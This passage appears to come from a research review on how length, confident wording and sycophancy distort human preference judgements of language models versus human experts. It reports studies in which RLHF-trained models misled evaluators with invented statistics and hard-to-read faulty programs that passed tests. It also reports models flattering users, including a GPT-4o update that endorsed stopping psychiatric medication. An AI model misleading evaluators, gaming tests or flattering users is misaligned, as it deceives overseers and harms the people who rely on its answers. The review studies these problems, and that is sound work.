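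Shapira and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Suh and colleagues, in which post-trained models predicted survey answers far worse than base models when neither received examples. This result counts against the idea that base models do better only when they can continue a record of someone's earlier choices. Base models may need less help with surveys because poll questions and their results are common on the web. A researcher who replaces survey respondents with an assistant therefore risks underestimating disagreement, and the personal descriptions that failed in Psych-201 may not correct this.

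### Training on people's choices

According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, supervised training on suitable examples can also bring a model's variety closer to that of the people it is meant to imitate, whether the model varies too little or, as sometimes happens, too much.

The same approach works for choices. *Turning large language models into cognitive models* (2023) reports that a model fine-tuned on people's behaviour in two psychological tasks could predict their behaviour in a third. Centaur extended this to many more tasks. It is a language model fine-tuned on Psych-101, a smaller predecessor of Psych-201, to make people's recorded responses, including their mistakes, more probable.

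Binz and colleagues then tested Centaur on experiments it had not seen in training. Its predictions improved by an average effect of 0.28, with a standard error of 0.10. This is about twice the average loss from training in reasoning, but still modest. On the bell-curve comparison used earlier, a score drawn from Centaur would be the better one about 58% of the time. Some of the gain may come from practice with the transcript format, which the new experiments shared.

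Centaur, like the copies of GPT-4o that learned to write like individual authors, shows that the training target matters more than whether a model is trained further. But Centaur's target suits an assistant poorly. A good model of human behaviour should predict that some people will say "seaplane" is not a word, while someone who asks an assistant wants to be told that it is. Binz and colleagues hope for training methods that produce a useful assistant and keep the base model's fidelity to human behaviour, but Centaur was not a test of whether one model can do both.

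## Can human preference be trusted to measure the gap?

Human preference shows which answers people like, but it is a poor guide to correctness when they cannot check the answers. In experiments, raters have favoured long answers, overlooked mistakes in confident ones and liked answers that agreed with them. Training on such choices can make a model's answers longer, more confident and more agreeable, and similar raters may then mistake the change for better quality. Preference is least reliable when lay people give one overall verdict on advice. The problem matters less when experts compare answers of equal length, or when a test or a known result shows which answer was right.

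### When training and testing share a mistake

RLHF trains a model on people's judgements, and researchers often use the same kind of judgement to decide whether the model's answers are as good as experts' answers. If most raters make the same mistake, it affects both training and evaluation, so the final comparison cannot reveal it.

Suppose an expert answers a question correctly in one sentence, while a model sometimes gives a longer, confident answer that contains a factual error. One rater in ten notices the error and chooses the short answer. Of the rest, 60% choose the long answer, so it wins 54% of comparisons. With a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.1$, the exact solution to the RLHF objective multiplies the model's odds of giving the long answer instead of the short one by about five. New raters then prefer the model's long answer to the expert's short one 54% of the time, and the model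 seems to have overtaken the expert.

New raters can detect reward over-optimisation, because the reward model's scores no longer match what people prefer, but they cannot detect the problem in this example, because people's choices are themselves wrong, even if the reward model predicts them perfectly.

### Length and formatting

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the improvement from RLHF came from longer answers. They trained LLaMA models with 7 billion parameters on three collections of preferences, including the human comparisons from WebGPT. On the WebGPT questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. When the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training, 2% of the gain in reward score remained on the WebGPT questions, 27% in a set of conversations and 53% on technical questions from Stack Exchange.

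Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for coming close to a target length. On the WebGPT questions, the resulting model won 56% of comparisons against the instruction-tuned model, and the model trained on the ordinary reward won 58%. Language models judged the comparisons, and they may favor long answers more than people do. Extra length doesn't fully explain the result. Picking the longest of eight answers from the instruction-tuned model gave even longer text but won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the reference model kept the trained model from padding its answers, so it learned to be more descriptive.

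A length-controlled win rate is an estimate of how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, developed it for the AlpacaEval benchmark, where a GPT-4 model is the judge. They first fit a formula to the judge's past choices:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \sigma\left((\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

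Here $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the difference in general quality between model $m$ and the baseline model $b$. The next term is the effect of length. In it, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the typical spread of the difference in length, and $\phi$ is how strongly length sways the judge. The tanh function levels off, so a tenth extra paragraph counts for less than the first. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. To get the length-controlled win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions.

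Suppose a model is 0.4 points worse than the baseline at equal length but gains 0.8 points from its longer answers. It would win 60% of the actual comparisons, but its length-controlled win rate would be 40%.

The correction makes a large difference in practice. Dubois and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo's standard answers with answers it gave when they asked it to be brief or detailed:

| Answers compared with GPT-4 Turbo's standard ones | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
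|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, asked to be concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, asked for as much detail as possible | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.0% | 40.4% |

So one sentence in the prompt could move the uncorrected win rate by 41 points. After the correction, the models that fell the most places in the ranking were open models trained with RLHF, which suggests that some of their apparent quality was due to the length of their answers.

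The correction also brought the benchmark's ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. But Arena voters are swayed by style too. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added length, headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley-Terry model behind the ranking. Length had by far the largest effect. With style held constant, GPT-4o-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Arena has since tried adding emoji and emotional tone to these controls, as Chen, Chiang and colleagues describe in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

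Correcting for length can also remove credit that an answer deserves. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) adds that the length-controlled estimate may be wrong for a model that never gives both short and long answers, because there is then little data for estimating the effect of length. When comparing models with people, it is safer to match the lengths of their answers before judging them.

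### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that raters can miss factual errors when a text sounds confident. They had models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, sometimes with a hidden instruction to sound either unsure or authoritative. Crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia and mark the errors in each text. The researchers checked a sample of 300 texts themselves. The table leaves out cases where the model refused the request.

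| Hidden instruction | Texts in which crowdworkers found a factual error | Texts in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative texts, which contained the most. They also thought the cautious texts were less accurate than the ordinary ones, although the cautious texts were more accurate, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

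A separate group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of texts by their own standards. Refusing a reasonable request lowered ratings most, and factual errors mattered much less. Texts that seemed more assertive also tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.68). Training a model on these ratings would therefore reward assertiveness and only weakly discourage factual errors.

It is less certain whether RLHF makes models more assertive. Llama 2, which had undergone RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose texts received similar ratings. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence because the models came from different developers and differed in many other ways.

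This bias can also distort comparisons with people. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in 8.3% of the human-written reference texts, compared with 4.2% to 6.9% for the four models tested alongside them. The human writers may have made more mistakes, or the crowdworkers may have marked more errors because the writers sounded less confident. The ratings can't show which, because the crowdworkers missed most of the errors in the other texts.

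### Persuasive wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether the training itself makes wrong answers harder to spot. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. They trained one version using a reward model trained on ratings of such arguments, and another using a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. In the other task, a different model wrote programs and was rewarded if they passed the two simplest tests, which imitated the checks people tend to make.

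Evaluators then judged answers from before and after RLHF. They had three minutes per story question, with the story in front of them, and ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
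| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Evaluators approved of more answers after RLHF, although the models had barely become more accurate. When the reward came from ratings of arguments, they did worse than chance. The trained model sometimes supported a wrong choice with invented statistics that evaluators found authoritative. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

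In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the experiment's code. During training, the model received only the beginning of each story, which in about 87% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. The model therefore had no way to learn which answers were correct and could improve its score only by making its answers sound convincing.

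Accuracy on the story task rose from 49% to 72% in a rerun that used the Arena-based reward, the full stories and a newer Llama model that could read them. This suggests that RLHF can teach a model to answer correctly when the reward model has the information it needs. The rerun did not repeat the human evaluation or retest the other two setups.

The original study therefore still shows that people can be easy to fool, but it is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to fool them. Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as realistic, because people who rate answers often cannot read everything needed to check them. Showing the model itself only part of the story is harder to defend. Still, the two studies together suggest that the risk is greatest when whoever provides the reward cannot tell whether an answer is true.

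### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it should correct them. Length and confidence mainly distort ratings, but sycophancy is also a direct difference between model and human answers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had decided that the poster had. The models took the poster's side 51% of the time, while the human figure is zero because of how the posts were chosen.

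In a 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Half got a version that agreed with users about as often as commercial models do, and the others got a more critical one. People who talked to the agreeable version felt about 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher for quality. Some of them may have been right about their conflict, since nobody heard the other side. But the experiment shows how people can give higher quality ratings to answers that make them behave worse.

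Human feedback could cause sycophancy, but the evidence is mixed. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined which features of an answer predicted people's choices in Anthropic's preference data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although the reward model also favoured truthful answers.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that answers should often agree with the user, since many users are correct. They had a language model judge how far each answer agreed with the user and whether it should have agreed. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. The difference was a little smaller in Chatbot Arena (28.4% and 19.8%) and almost vanished in Community Alignment (15.8% and 14.3%), a collection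 of choices by people in five countries. The difference was often largest where the language model judged that the answer should agree with the user.

Who gives the feedback seems to matter, especially when users are wrong. For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, Arena voters chose the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, so they may enjoy agreement more than someone who rates another person's conversation.

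OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Within days, users reported that it was praising terrible business ideas and supporting dangerous decisions, such as stopping psychiatric medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. It later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI had released the update even though some internal testers had raised concerns. Users' ratings differ from paid raters' comparisons, so the episode is not evidence that every form of RLHF has this effect.

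### How agreeable are models in 2026?

Models still favour the user's side, though they do not seem to be getting worse. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measured sycophancy in a chatbot's conversations about 30 economic decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the user was already inclined to do. The researchers also sent standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these were about as sycophantic as the chatbot, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

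The effect on people's choices was less alarming than most researchers had expected. Among 1,500 participants, the chatbot's advice brought the choices of people with opposite inclinations 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something from the arguments and took the flattery into account. A more sycophantic version of the chatbot narrowed the gap less, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable.

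That last result seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, whose participants preferred the more agreeable version. Both results can be true if people like a moderate amount of agreement, because Cheng and colleagues compared a typical level with a lower one, while the other study compared it with a higher one. People may also want more support in a personal quarrel than in a decision about investments.

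Giving a model information about the user can make it more sycophantic. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before a question, 14 models agreed inappropriately about seven percentage points more often. Blind comparisons of answers to single, anonymous questions would miss this effect, though many people now use assistants that store information about them.

### Better ways to judge

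The most obvious remedy is to use experts as raters. Hosking and colleagues found factual errors in their ordinary texts nearly five times as often as crowdworkers did. But they were checking their own experiment, so extra care may explain as much of the difference as expertise. The clinicians who rated Med-PaLM's answers also caught many errors. But experts are expensive, and they disagree with one another on many cases.

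Asking raters about accuracy separately seems to help less if they are not experts. Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers to mark specific types of error. When shown an answer to a different request, the crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in it. Their general impression seems to have affected their judgement of the facts. *Style Over Substance*, by Wu and Aji, tested crowdworkers, experts and language models on deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than short or ungrammatical ones. Scoring each quality separately made the language models much better at judging accuracy, but the crowdworkers did not improve significantly.

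Written scoring lists can direct attention to what matters, but they can also introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write some lists that stressed a value such as empathy or supportiveness and others that played it down. Training a small Llama model on the lists that stressed these values made it agree inappropriately about three percentage points more often. The researchers had picked the values because they seemed likely to have this effect; among randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. Lists that reward specific advice instead of general warmth should be less likely to introduce this bias.

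Other language models can help raters by criticising an answer, writing tests for a program or arguing for the opposite view. This might have helped the evaluators whose own tests missed the faulty programs. But Wen and colleagues note that researchers have rarely tried these methods on subtle, misleading errors, where raters need the most help.

Where a program can check the answer, developers can avoid raters' mistakes. When Wen and colleagues trained their models on correctness instead of predicted human approval, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often. This supports using program-checked rewards wherever a task allows them.

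Replacing human raters with a language model makes judging cheaper, but not necessarily more accurate. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that model judges prioritized style over factuality and safety, and that their preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge or instruction following. Researchers usually check such judges by how often they agree with people, which is a weak test if the people are wrong. A judge that perfectly imitated Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers would also miss most of the factual errors. HealthBench compared its grader with physicians, which is a better standard, but any bias the physicians share would still go unnoticed.

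### Which results these errors weaken

Human preference is least trustworthy when lay judges compare a long, confident model answer with a shorter or more hesitant human one. This applies to the early comparisons of ChatGPT with forum users and, to some extent, to the ratings of couple therapy. Length cannot explain why the British public preferred ChatGPT's legal advice, but the lawyers' hedging might.

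WebGPT's narrow lead over its human demonstrators is also doubtful, because it is smaller than the 14 points GPT-4 Turbo gained when asked for detail. However, the judge in that case was a language model.

Other results are more reliable because the study design addressed at least one of these errors. The law professors' comparison and the OpenScholar study both accounted for answer length, and many translation judges marked errors against the source text. The tutoring trial counted pupils' correct answers instead of relying on ratings.

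These errors mostly favour models over people, so human wins, such as those in literature reviews and Chinese medical consultations, are more convincing. But prejudice against AI can favour people.

For some requests, such as a bedtime story, the quality of an answer depends mostly on how much the reader enjoys it. Non-experts' preferences are then a reasonable measure of quality, although they do not measure variety.
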